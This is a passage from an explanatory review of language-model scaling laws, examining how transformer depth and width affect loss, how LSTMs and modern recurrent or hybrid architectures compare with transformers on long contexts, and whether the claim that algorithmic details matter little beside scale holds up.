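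The fitted exponents also look doubtful. The number of parameters in the layers grows as depth times width squared, so the two exponents imply that the best model size grows as $C^{0.12 + 2 \times 0.34}$, or $C^{0.80}$. Hoffmann and colleagues found about $C^{0.50}$, and even the 2020 exponent, which later work corrected, was only 0.73. Such exponents can also depend heavily on which data are fitted. With one fitting method, McLeish and colleagues got an exponent for model size of 0.46 from all their checkpoints and 0.80 from only those past 120 billion tokens. Fahim and Karim may still be right that width should grow faster than depth, since Dey and colleagues also found that the best ratio of width to depth rises with model size.

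### Mathematics and images

Soon after the first paper, many of the same OpenAI researchers compared model shapes on other kinds of data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* reports that image and mathematics models did best with an aspect ratio of about 5, compared with about 100 for text models. At 50 million parameters, a model has 55 layers at the first ratio and 7 or 8 at the second.

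The mathematics result is the closest of these to a test of reasoning. A program generated problems in algebra, arithmetic, calculus, probability and other areas. The models read them character by character, and the loss counted only the characters in the answers. The models compared for shape had the same ratio of attention to feed-forward parameters as the language models, so a difference in that ratio cannot explain why deeper models did better.

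Depth may help here because each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take before it writes the next character. A nested expression may require several such steps, and widening the layers doesn't add more. This explanation is plausible, but the image models also performed best at the same ratio of about 5, and predicting the next colour value in a photograph doesn't obviously require multi-step reasoning. The advantage of depth may have more to do with how the data are structured than with reasoning.

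Either way, the best shape depends on the data, which limits the 2020 claim. A ratio that is ideal for web text is about 20 times too large for these mathematics problems. A language model's training text contains some mathematics, but usually too little for poor performance on it to show up in the average loss.

### Scores after fine-tuning

A model's shape can also affect how well it does after fine-tuning, which is further training on particular tasks. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) trained over 200 T5 models with 5 million to 30 billion parameters. T5 models are transformers with one stack of layers for reading the input and another for writing the output. The researchers pretrained them to fill in missing stretches of web text, then fine-tuned them on 17 language-understanding tasks, including answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from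 another.

As in the 2020 paper, pretraining loss depended on model size and hardly on shape. After fine-tuning, performance was much less closely related to size. The table compares four standard T5 models with deeper versions of the next smaller model. The score is the average over three groups of tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 223 million | 1.752 | 79.16 |
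| Small, with 24 layers | 193 million | 1.783 | 79.92 |
| Large | 738 million | 1.605 | 82.87 |
| Base, with 36 layers | 621 million | 1.626 | 82.89 |
| XL | 2.9 billion | 1.487 | 84.38 |
| Large, with 36 layers | 1.1 billion | 1.564 | 85.27 |
| XXL | 11.3 billion | 1.430 | 85.20 |
| XL, with 32 layers | 3.8 billion | 1.500 | 85.42 |

In every pair, the deeper model is smaller and has a higher pretraining loss, but its average score is at least as good. The 36-layer version of Large scores 0.9 points higher than XL with less than 40% of the parameters, even though its loss is about 5% higher, so choosing between the two by pretraining loss would give the worse model for these tasks.

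Tay and colleagues recommend adding layers before enlarging a model in any other way, up to about 32 to 36 layers, where the relative gains level off. Changing the number of attention heads had little effect. They claim that one model matches Base's quality closely with 50% fewer parameters, but their figures support a saving of 40%, since the 16-layer version of Small, which scores 78.73, has 134 million parameters.

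The comparisons at the largest sizes exaggerate how much depth matters in ordinary models. The standard XL and XXL have the same width as Large, 1,024. Most of their extra parameters are in very large feed-forward layers, which expand the vector 16-fold in XL and 64-fold in XXL, compared with 4-fold in most transformers. A design that extreme may do badly for reasons largely unrelated to depth. In the two smaller pairs, which keep the usual factor of 4, the deeper models lead by 0.8 and 0.02 points. The table has one score per model, so differences this small could be partly chance. On 12 further tasks, the 24-layer version of Small did better than Base on 7, tied on 4 and lost on 1, though mostly by less than a point.

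Tay and colleagues accept that a very large model will normally beat a tiny one whatever their shapes. Their claim is about models of similar size, which are the ones engineers have to choose between in practice. The Gemstones results fit this claim. McLeish and colleagues tested their models on eight benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, without fine-tuning, and could predict the average error fairly well from the loss. The data points scattered more than in earlier work, which McLeish and colleagues attribute to the variety of shapes. Among their models of about 1 billion parameters, accuracy at a similar compute budget increased from 8 layers to 18 and again to 36, and the deeper models also had lower loss.

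### Training time and speed in use

Deep models do less well when the budget is measured in GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) instead of FLOP. The Gemstones team timed each training step and found that wider models reached a given loss in fewer GPU-hours. The researchers suspect that this is largely due to their software, which split the work within each layer among processors instead of assigning different layers to different processors. Splitting the work this way suits wide layers, so the ranking could change with another arrangement.

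T5 showed the same trade-off. The 36-layer version of Base used about 15% less compute than Large but completed about 3 training steps per second, compared with Large's 4. Tay and colleagues also tested deeper image classifiers. A small vision transformer extended to 28 layers used 3% more compute than the standard base model and ran 20% slower, but it was more accurate, scoring 61.6% against 58.9% on a test with ten labelled examples per class.

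Training speed is only a rough guide to how fast a model generates text. The model produces one token at a time, so each layer has much less work to spread over the hardware than in training. A 108-layer model also has to run more than four times as many layers in sequence for each token as a 23-layer model.

Deeper models also need more memory during use. A transformer normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, which takes $2 \times n_{\text{layer}} \times d_{\text{model}}$ numbers per token. At 1.5 billion parameters, a model with an aspect ratio of 10 stores about 232,000 numbers per token, and one with a ratio of 100 stores about 108,000. Two models with the same loss and number of parameters can therefore differ by about a factor of two in the memory they need for each user's conversation.

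### Short paths through a deep network

Kaplan and colleagues briefly offered one possible explanation for why depth matters so little to the loss on text. The loss would be independent of depth if deep transformers effectively behaved as ensembles, or collections, of shallower ones. Veit and colleagues (2016) had suggested this for ResNets, image-recognition networks that, like transformers, add each layer's output to a running total.

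The idea comes from expanding the sum. With two layers $f$ and $g$ and an input $x$, the output is $x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$. If $g$ is roughly linear, this is close to

$$x + f(x) + g(x) + g(f(x)),$$

which has one term for each route through the network: skip both layers, use only the first, use only the second, or use both. A network of $L$ layers has $2^L$ such routes. Most of them pass through about half the layers, but long routes can contribute very little. Take a toy network of 48 layers in which every layer multiplies its input by 1/48 and adds the result to the stream. The output is $(1 + 1/48)^{48}$, or 2.69, times the input, and routes through three layers or fewer supply 98% of it. The toy network has 48 layers but works almost entirely as a collection of very shallow ones.

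If real transformers work like this, removing one layer from a trained model should do limited damage, because the routes that skip it remain. Rearranging the same parameters into more or fewer layers should also make little difference, as long as there are enough layers for the short routes that matter.

The first prediction has some support. According to McLeish and colleagues, Gromov and colleagues (2024) found that the later layers of language models do less than the earlier ones and that engineers can prune them. But a layer that is dispensable after training may still have helped the model learn, and the Gemstones with more layers reached lower losses for the same compute. The second prediction fails outside text, because mathematics and image models are also transformers and did best with far more layers than text models of the same size.

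Another possibility, suggested by Dey and colleagues' work, is that the training rules produce the ensemble-like behaviour. Their theory concerns "lazy" layers, whose parameters change so little in training that the effect of the change is approximately linear. When all the layers are lazy, the total effect of training is roughly a sum of separate contributions from each layer, so a deep model gains little from having its layers in sequence. Among the rules they studied, only $\alpha = 1$ keeps every layer from becoming lazy as depth grows. If they are right, some of the insensitivity to depth in earlier experiments came from training methods that made poor use of deep networks. That would also explain why deep models improved most under CompleteP.

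### Width as a limit on useful depth

Levine and colleagues (2020) start from what a transformer can express, which they measure by its separation rank. They divide the input tokens into two groups and write the network's function as a sum of products, in which one factor depends only on the first group and the other only on the second. The separation rank is the smallest number of products needed. A higher rank means the network can represent more complicated interactions between the groups.

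Adding layers raises this capacity quickly at first, but each layer must pass its results through a vector of limited width. From this limit, Levine and colleagues derive a width-dependent depth beyond which adding layers is no longer worthwhile. According to McLeish and colleagues' summary of the result, the best depth for large models grows only as the logarithm of the width. Doubling the width therefore increases the best depth by a fixed number of layers instead of doubling it, so larger models should have larger aspect ratios.

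This theory accounts for more of the evidence than the ensemble explanation. It allows both a steep penalty for very shallow models, which Kaplan and colleagues saw with fewer than two layers, and a broad region where depth and width are nearly interchangeable. Dey and colleagues observed the predicted rise in the best ratio as models grew from 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. But several other rules, including the power laws of Fahim and Karim, would give a similar rise over this range, so the observation doesn't show that the rise is logarithmic.

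The theory describes how much a network can represent, not how well it will predict text after a given amount of training. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) notes that existing theory cannot justify a fixed ratio of width to depth as compute-optimal, or separate the individual effects of width and depth from the effect of total parameter count. The common practice of keeping the ratio fixed as models grow therefore has little theoretical support, and the limited experimental evidence suggests that the ratio should rise.

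### Data and the exponent

Another explanation looks to the data. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that the exponent for model size depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, $d$, which is the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. Suppose a model with $N$ parameters divides the space of possible inputs into about $N$ regions and fits a simple linear function in each. The width of a region is then proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. The error of a linear fit grows as the square of that width, and the reducible loss grows as the square of the error, so

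$$L_{\text{reducible}} \propto \left(N^{-1/d}\right)^4 = N^{-4/d}.$$

Depth and the number of heads do not appear in this formula. If the formula is right, changing the shape can move the curve up or down but cannot change its slope.

OpenAI's image experiments are a useful check on the theory because they used essentially the same models on the same pictures at different resolutions. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* subtracts a floor for the irreducible loss and gives exponents for model size of 0.24 at 8 × 8 pixels, 0.22 at 16 × 16 and 0.13 at 32 × 32. The theory predicts a fall in the exponent, since more detailed images can vary in more ways. Under its formula, the first and last exponents would correspond to about 17 and 31 dimensions. These results support the idea that the data helps set the exponent, but they don't measure $d$ independently. The paper's exponent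 for language, 0.070, isn't directly comparable because it comes from a fit without a floor.

This theory explains why models of different shapes might improve at the same rate, but not why their losses are so close to begin with. It is also in some tension with the later experiments. If the best aspect ratio rises with size, a series of models with a fixed ratio will gradually fall behind the best shape, and its loss curve will be slightly less steep. This could be hard to detect over a wide range of sizes, because loss changes little near the best ratio.

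### How wide the flat range is

For text models of up to about 2 billion parameters, aspect ratios from roughly 10 to 100 seem to give nearly the same loss for the same compute. Ratios near 10 require CompleteP or something similar, and models with these ratios do noticeably worse with less suitable tuning. Loss rises slowly above the range. The 2020 team's 6-layer model, with a ratio of 715, had a loss within 3% of the 48-layer model's. The upper limit is lower for very small models, because a large ratio leaves them with only two or three layers.

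The range applies to average loss on ordinary text. For the mathematics problems and images, its centre is near 5. The deeper of two models can score better after fine-tuning even when its pretraining loss is higher, but the wider one trains faster on common software and uses less memory.

Above 2 billion parameters, the evidence is limited and inconsistent. At about 7 billion, Fahim and Karim's shallower model did better than their deeper one. McLeish and colleagues cite the report on Google's Gemma 2, in which the deeper of two 9-billion-parameter models scored slightly higher on a range of benchmarks, though the report gives few details. Neither comparison shows whether the flat range widens, narrows or moves as models grow.

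## Transformers against LSTMs on short and long contexts

Besides varying the depth and width of their transformers, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, which use a different kind of layer, on the same text and with the same 1,024-token context. They plotted the comparison in two panels.

The left panel shows the loss, averaged over the whole context, against the number of non-embedding parameters, with one curve for transformers and one each for LSTMs of 1, 2 and 4 layers. The transformers reach a lower loss, most clearly at the larger sizes, and adding LSTM layers does not eliminate the difference.

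The right panel breaks the average down by position in the context, for models ranging from about 400,000 parameters to a few hundred million. The LSTMs predict early tokens as well as the transformers do, but they stop improving before the hundredth token, while the transformers keep improving through all 1,024. Positions after the hundredth make up 90% of each passage, so the average in the left panel mostly measures how well a model uses distant text.

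The tie on early tokens partly reflects the transformers' long training context. Kaplan and colleagues also trained some transformers with a context of only 8 tokens, and even modestly sized ones could beat the largest 1,024-token models on very early positions, because they could use all their capacity for short-range patterns. Training with a long context makes a transformer somewhat less accurate at the start of a passage but more accurate later on. The transformer also learns short-range patterns before longer-range ones.

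### What a plateau at 100 tokens would cost

For a transformer of fixed size, the loss at position $T$ falls roughly as a power law in $T$ towards a constant. Kaplan and colleagues fitted this to six transformers, and the lowest of the six curves is

$$L(T) = 2.3 + 5.4 \times T^{-0.62}.$$

It is the lowest, so it presumably belongs to the largest of the six, whose size the paper does not give. Averaging the formula over 1,024 positions gives 2.48 nats, the loss that $L(N)$ predicts for about 560 million parameters. Rounding in the 2.3 alone could put the parameter count anywhere from 440 to 740 million.

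Now imagine a model that matches this transformer up to the hundredth token and then stops improving.

| Position | Transformer fit | Model that stops at 100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.60 | 3.60 | none |
| 100 | 2.61 | 2.61 | none |
| 200 | 2.50 | 2.61 | 4% |
| 500 | 2.41 | 2.61 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2.37 | 2.61 | 10% |

This example is only illustrative, as the 2020 paper gives no such formula for its LSTMs. The hypothetical model's loss is 10% higher by the end of the passage and 6.7% higher on average over all 1,024 positions. Under the 2020 compute law, offsetting that average increase would take about 3.7 times the compute.

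The penalty depends on the length of the passage. The same imaginary model would have an average loss only 1.9% higher with 256 tokens, but 11% higher with 8,192 tokens, if the fit held that far. So any figure for the transformer's advantage in the 2020 results applies only to a particular context length.

Kaplan and colleagues thought the power law in $T$ might come from long-range correlations in language, or from the architecture and the way it trains. They also found larger exponents for larger models, which they took as a sign that those models recognize patterns from less context. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* supports the first explanation. It measures how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as more preceding tokens are known, and uses that rate to predict how fast loss improves with more training data. If this is right, a model that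 cannot use text beyond a certain distance should stop following the data scaling law once it has trained on enough text.

### How far back an LSTM can use text

The LSTM's fixed-size state holds far less than the keys and values that attention keeps. A hypothetical LSTM with 4 layers of width 2,500 has 200 million non-embedding parameters. Each layer carries two vectors forward, so the whole network's state is 20,000 numbers. A transformer of about the same size, with 16 layers of width 1,020, stores 32,640 numbers for each token, so it holds more than the LSTM after one token and 33 million numbers after 1,024 tokens.

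In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) provide independent evidence of how LSTMs use this small state. They altered the preceding text given to trained LSTM language models at test time, by cutting it off, shuffling it or removing words, and measured how much worse the predictions became. The datasets were Penn Treebank, drawn from the *Wall Street Journal*, and WikiText-2, drawn from Wikipedia.

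"Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away" defined an LSTM's effective context as the length beyond which more text improved perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by no more than about 1%. This was about 150 tokens on Penn Treebank and 250 on WikiText-2, whereas "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported a plateau before 100 tokens. The 1% threshold may partly explain the difference, because a 1% change in perplexity is only 0.01 nats, which would be hard to see on a plot of per-token loss. The datasets and vocabularies also differ. Both results put the useful range far below 1,024 tokens.

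Within that range, the LSTMs used distant text much more coarsely than nearby text. Shuffling the words in a 20-token span raised the loss a lot if the span was the most recent one, but very little if it was further back. Beyond 50 tokens, shuffling or reversing all the words had no effect on the loss. Replacing them with random text raised it, so the models had retained some information about which words had occurred, but not about their order. Khandelwal and colleagues describe this as a rough representation of the topic.

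The models' ability to repeat earlier words followed the same pattern. When the next word had appeared in the last 50 tokens, deleting the earlier occurrence hurt the prediction more than deleting all the distant text. When the word had appeared only further back, deleting that occurrence hurt less than deleting all the distant text, and replacing it with another word made no difference. A name from the start of an article might therefore help an LSTM predict related words later without helping it produce the name again. A transformer can use attention to look up the earlier occurrence directly.

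### Whether the 2020 comparison was fair

The most obvious worry is that the LSTMs may have been poorly tuned. Kaplan and colleagues describe them only briefly and report no separate search for settings that suited them. Two papers from 2017 had given good reason to want one. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* compared several recurrent designts after an extensive automated search over settings for each, and found that standard LSTMs outperformed newer designs that had supposedly surpassed them. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* independently reached the same conclusion, and improved the best published perplexity on Penn Treebank by about one point with an ordinary LSTM.

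Better tuning might therefore have lowered the LSTM curves in 2020, but it is less likely to have moved the plateau. Khandelwal and colleagues studied the well-tuned kind of LSTM from the second of these papers and retrained it with different sizes, amounts of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training) and numbers of steps that error signals could travel back. The perplexity changed, but the effect of shortening the context stayed the same. This evidence is limited because the models were trained on little text, 0.9 million tokens in one dataset and 2.1 million in the other, WikiText-2. WebText2 was about 10,000 times larger than WikiText-2, and a model may need a lot of text to learn long-range patterns.

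Comparing at equal $N$ instead of equal compute put the LSTMs at little disadvantage. An LSTM layer of width $d$ computes three gates and a proposed update, each with one $d \times d$ matrix for the input and another for the previous output, so it has about $8d^2$ parameters. Both architectures use each parameter once per token, so the usual estimate of $2N$ operations per token for a forward pass holds for both. The LSTM in the example above is wider than its transformer counterpart, so its final output step takes more operations. With that step and the attention comparisons included, the LSTM needs about 20% more operations per token, so equal compute would favour the transformer slightly more than equal $N$ did.

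A comparison at equal training time would have favoured the transformer even more, because transformers train faster than LSTMs on modern hardware. The loss curves in the 2020 paper don't account for this difference in speed.

The comparison also used a single context length of 1,024 tokens, and the two architectures might have performed nearly equally on passages of 100 tokens. The result is therefore narrow, but the test was still fair to the LSTM, since 1,024 tokens is only a few pages of text and people use language models on far longer documents.

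### Recurrence over depth

The recurrent transformers in the 2020 paper did slightly better than standard transformers at equal parameter count $N$ but slightly worse at equal compute. These models, also called Universal Transformers, are recurrent in depth rather than along the text, so they still use attention at every step.

Reusing parameters lowered the loss only slightly, which was too little to justify the extra compute. A recurrent transformer that applies each parameter four times uses as much compute per token as a standard transformer with four times the parameters. By $L(N)$, quadrupling the parameters of a standard transformer lowers its loss by about 10%, since $4^{-0.076} \approx 0.90$, so reuse would have to lower the loss by the same amount to be as effective. This result isn't evidence about the LSTM's plateau, because the recurrent transformer kept self-attention, which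 the LSTM lacked.

### Recurrent layers that train in parallel

Since 2020, researchers have built recurrent layers that address both of the LSTM's handicaps, its small state and its slow training. Mamba, by Gu and Dao, was an influential early example. It and many of its successors make the update linear in the state:

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + B_t,$$

where $A_t$ and $B_t$ depend on the current input but not on the previous state. Substituting one step into the next gives

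$$S_{t+1} = A_{t+1}A_t\, S_{t-1} + (A_{t+1}B_t + B_{t+1}),$$

which has the same form as a single step. A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and cover 1,024 tokens in about 10 rounds. In an ordinary LSTM, the gates depend on the previous output through a nonlinear function, so this shortcut is not available.

The other change is a larger state, usually a matrix in place of a vector. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that several recent models use, is a good example. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give the update for their version as

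$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t.$$

The vectors $q_t$, $k_t$ and $v_t$ are a query, a key and a value, as in attention, and $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1. The last term of the update writes the current value into the matrix under the current key. Multiplying the matrix by a query that resembles an old key retrieves the value stored under that key. The factor $\alpha_t$ shrinks everything already in the matrix, and the bracket weakens, erases or reverses what the matrix held under the new key before the layer writes the new value.

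In their 7-billion-parameter model, each such layer has 30 heads, each with a 192-by-96 matrix, for a total of about 553,000 numbers. An ordinary LSTM layer of width 4,096 would carry 8,192. But retrieval is exact only when the keys are at right angles to each other, and a 96-dimensional space has room for only 96 such keys. With more keys, the stored values begin to interfere with each other.

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) offers some direct evidence that the size and power of the state matter most on long text. Its recurrent layers use a small model as their state and train it as they process text. The paper tested two versions, one with a linear model and one with a small neural network, on books with contexts from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. With matched FLOPs, the neural network did better on long contexts but worse on short ones, where the larger state wasted compute because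 there was little to store.

### Loss at equal compute

Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) made the most extensive comparison of a modern LSTM with transformers in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*. Their xLSTM models use only the cell variant with a matrix memory, which can train in parallel, and alternate it with feed-forward layers, as a transformer does with attention. They trained 380 of these models and 292 transformers built like Meta's Llama 2. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Most passages were 8,192 tokens long, eight times the length in the 2020 experiments.

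xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget Beck and colleagues tested, from about $10^{18}$ to nearly $10^{23}$ FLOP. This reverses the ranking from 2020, but the reversal owes more to xLSTM's lower compute use than to better predictions at the same model size. When they plotted the loss of the compute-optimal models against their number of parameters, both architectures fell close to a single line. The best xLSTM for a given budget had more parameters because its recurrent layers used less compute than attention. A comparison at equal $N$, like the one in 2020, would have missed most of this advantage.

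The long passages matter a great deal in this comparison. By the 2020 formula for a forward pass, comparing tokens in attention increases the layers' compute by a fraction of $n_{\text{ctx}}/(12\,d_{\text{model}})$. This was only about 5% for the largest GPT-2 shape in the 2020 experiments, but with 8,192 tokens it is 17% at a width of 4,096 and 89% at a width of 768. Beck and colleagues also tested contexts of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens, and found that as the context grew, the compute-optimal transformer shrank while the compute-optimal xLSTM stayed about the same size.

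This result may not hold for transformers in general, for two reasons. The training recipe came from an earlier xLSTM model, so if it favored one architecture, this time it was probably xLSTM. The transformers also used full attention in every layer, whereas many newer ones limit most layers to a window of recent tokens, which takes much less compute on long passages.

*ParaRNN* (2025) tested closer relatives of the 2020 LSTM. It introduced a way to train nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel and applied it to adapted versions of the LSTM and the GRU, a similar network with fewer gates. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and were trained on passages of about 2,000 tokens. At about 400 million parameters, the GRU had a perplexity of 18.56 against 17.00 for a transformer, a gap of 0.09 nats, or about 3% of the loss. In the illustration above, extended to passages of this length, a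 model that stopped improving at 100 tokens would be behind by about 0.21 nats. The models and text differ too much for an exact comparison, but the smaller gap suggests that the adapted GRU keeps improving past 100 tokens.

The same GRU did better than the transformer on several question-answering and common-sense benchmarks, despite its higher perplexity. It scored 38.7% to the transformer's 36.1% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Such tests involve little text, so they are a poor guide to performance on long contexts.

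### Hybrids of recurrence and attention

Most of the large recurrent language models of the past two years keep some attention layers. Merrill and colleagues list Kimi Linear (2025), Qwen 3.5 (2026) and several other such hybrids, with up to 9 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. They argue that none of these models had been compared with a transformer in a well-controlled experiment at large scale, and they built Olmo Hybrid to make that comparison.

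Olmo Hybrid is based on Olmo 3, a transformer with full attention in a quarter of its layers and a sliding window of 4,096 tokens in the rest. The hybrid replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The two models have nearly the same training data and settings, and their parameter counts are close, at 7.0 billion for the hybrid and 6.8 billion for Olmo 3. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. Both models use about the same compute per token, so the hybrid also needed less compute by about the same percentages. Olmo 3 needed about 1.5 times as much compute as the hybrid to reach the same loss.

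Merrill and colleagues tested whether the saving holds at other sizes by training transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with five training durations at each size. They fitted the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to each type. When they left all five constants free, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish the architectures. When they fixed both exponents at 0.22, the clearest difference was in $B$, which multiplies the training-data term. $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and 94.9 for the transformer (88.7 to 102.0).

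Because $B$ is divided by $D^{0.22}$, a 12% reduction in $B$ means that $(94.9/83.7)^{1/0.22}$, or about 1.8, times fewer tokens are needed to keep that term the same. The direct projections of loss are less certain. At $10^{22}$ FLOP the fits give 2.267 nats for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 in the transformer's. The full 7-billion-parameter runs are better evidence that the advantage is real, though there is only one for each model.

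The purely recurrent model did less well. According to the fits, at 1 billion parameters it would need about 20% more training tokens than a transformer to reach the study's target loss. Merrill and colleagues project that it would overtake the transformer at larger sizes, but the projection extrapolates from models of at most 1 billion parameters to models of up to 70 billion.

### Recall over long distances

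A model can have a low average loss and still fail to find a particular fact in a long text, because most tokens are predictable from what came shortly before. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) compared two modifications of Mamba-2 that keep the model stable on long text. The one with the better average perplexity over a range of context lengths (13.00 against 13.72) scored worse on LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents (9.57 against 13.73).

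Merrill and colleagues tested recall separately from other abilities by training small models on short pieces of code. In one task, the code assigns a value of 0 or 1 to each entry in a long list, and the model must give the value of one entry. The transformer was nearly perfect and the hybrid was perfect. The purely recurrent model was right 83% of the time with 64 entries and 68% with 128, where guessing would give about 50%. Its accuracy would be expected to fall as it has to store more items in a state of fixed size.

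Another task favoured recurrence. The code changed some variables step by step, and the model had to work out a final value. The recurrent model and the hybrid stayed nearly perfect as the number of steps grew, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. A third task combined the two by using the updated variables to choose which entry to look up, and only the hybrid could still do it at the hardest settings. The factor of 2 in the update formula lets a layer reverse the sign of something it has stored, which helps it track values that switch back and forth. Without that factor, the hybrid's accuracy on the combined task fell to 57%. Merrill and colleagues point out that Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 do not use this version of the formula.

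These tasks are artificial, and a trained language model could behave differently. Full-size recurrent models also fail recall tests, though for a slightly different reason. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) hid a five-digit number in a long text and asked Mamba-2 models to repeat it. All but the smallest were almost always right within 8,000 tokens, but all did badly beyond 16,000, even when the number was among the most recent tokens. These texts were far longer than those the models were trained on, and the models' state no longer worked properly. Gradual forgetting would have affected the oldest tokens first.

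Hybrids do much better on RULER, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find and combine information in texts of increasing length. Merrill and colleagues adapted their models to long texts in two ways. YaRN adjusts the position encoding, and DroPE removes it after most of the training.

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
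| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

Merrill and colleagues highlight the hybrid's 14.1-point lead over Olmo 3 at 64,000 tokens, but the hybrid used DroPE and Olmo 3 used YaRN. When both use YaRN, the lead is 6.0 points, so more than half of the 14.1-point lead may come from the change in position encoding. At 4,000 tokens, the transformer is ahead by 3 points. Olmo 3 also has full attention in only a quarter of its layers. A transformer with full attention throughout might do better at long range, but it would need much more memory. For 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer with 32 heads stores 512 mebibytes, while a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1.

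### Whether the gap belonged to recurrence or to the LSTM

Most of the 2020 gap in average loss seems to have come from the LSTM's design rather than recurrence in general. Recurrent models with larger states now match or beat transformers at equal compute on passages eight times as long, which would be hard to explain if recurrence itself prevented models from using text beyond the first hundred tokens. The *ParaRNN* result also supports this, since its networks still have nonlinear updates like those of the original LSTM and GRU.

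It is harder to say which part of the LSTM limited its performance, because modern recurrent models changed more than the state. xLSTM, for example, also has feed-forward layers between its recurrent ones and benefits from several more years of work on training methods. These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement a 2020 LSTM would have gained from those other changes alone. The experiments with larger states on books suggest that state size accounts for a good part of the improvement, at least on long text.

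Any recurrent model with a fixed-size state eventually fails at exact recall because the state runs out of room. A larger state matrix delays this failure, and keeping a few attention layers largely avoids it. As the 2020 result indicated, attention gives access to distant text that a recurrent state cannot fully replace, but a language model does not need attention in every layer to get that benefit.

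## The inference that algorithmic details matter little

By themselves, the results on depth, width and LSTMs do not settle how much algorithms matter. A broader conclusion nevertheless grew up around the 2020 paper, and the reasoning behind it runs roughly like this:

1. Changing a transformer's shape at a fixed size barely changes its loss.
2. Changing many of its training settings barely changes the loss either.
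3. Adding parameters, data and compute lowers the loss a lot, and by a predictable amount.
4. Therefore work on algorithms matters little beside scale.

The first three statements are close to what Kaplan and colleagues reported for the conditions they tested. The last one covers many things they never varied.

### What the authors said

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance depends very weakly on "other architectural hyperparameters such as depth vs. width", and only "within reasonable limits". A hyperparameter is a number that researchers choose before training, such as the number of layers. Elsewhere in the paper they make the stronger claim that the precise architectural hyperparameters are "unimportant compared to the overall scale", but this claim is still about numbers chosen within a transformer. A reader could easily take the phrase "architectural details" in the abstract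 to include the kind of layer, although the examples given there are width and depth.

The most suggestive passage compares the scaling laws with the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas in a way "independent of most of the details" of its molecules. By analogy, one might predict a model's loss from a few large-scale quantities without knowing much about the model's parts. Kaplan and colleagues offered this only as a possible interpretation. They had no theory from which to derive the scaling laws and did not know which results were universal and which depended on the structure of language.

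The analogy is also weaker than it looks. Physicists know that the ideal gas law uses the same constant for every gas because they have tested many gases, but nearly all the 2020 runs used one kind of network. Varying that network's depth and width is more like changing the shape of the container than changing the gas.

Kaplan and colleagues thought some algorithmic improvements were worth pursuing because scale was so valuable. Their paper suggested research on speeding up the early part of training, because compute-efficient runs take relatively few steps. It also suggested sparse or branching networks, which are easier to spread over many processors, and methods that enlarge a network while it trains.

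### Those who went further

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, did more than the scaling paper to spread the broader conclusion that algorithmic details matter little. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and a very similar design. Its loss stayed close to the predicted trend, and it could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

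Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took this as evidence that large, simple networks develop abilities that most researchers thought would need "complicated architectures & fancy algorithms". His strong form of the hypothesis is that "once we find a scalable architecture", such as self-attention, training ever larger networks on enough varied data will produce ever more sophisticated behaviour. He thought even recurrent networks would probably have worked, and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency.

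Branwen nevertheless called GPT-3's architecture "magnificently obsolete", complained about its short context, and noted that tuning settings automatically during training might make it more than three times faster. He claimed that simple, known algorithms would be good enough given sufficient compute, which is easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that better algorithms would make little difference.

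Branwen's own cost forecast depends on this distinction. In an extrapolation he admitted was irresponsible, he estimated that a model as good as a human at predicting text would have cost about $10 trillion to train in 2020 and would cost about $1 billion in 2038. The forecast assumes that better hardware and algorithms together halve the price of a given level of performance every 16 months. If algorithms stopped improving, the price would take longer to fall that far.

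Dario Amodei, the last-named author of the 2020 paper and now chief executive of Anthropic, holds a similar view, so there is no clean line between what the authors believed and what readers added. He explained it to Patel, in *Dario Amodei* (2026), as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", the title of a document he dates to 2017. Cleverness and new techniques, he said, do not matter very much. He recalled listing seven things that do:

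- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- two items to do with normalization and conditioning, which keep the numbers inside the network stable

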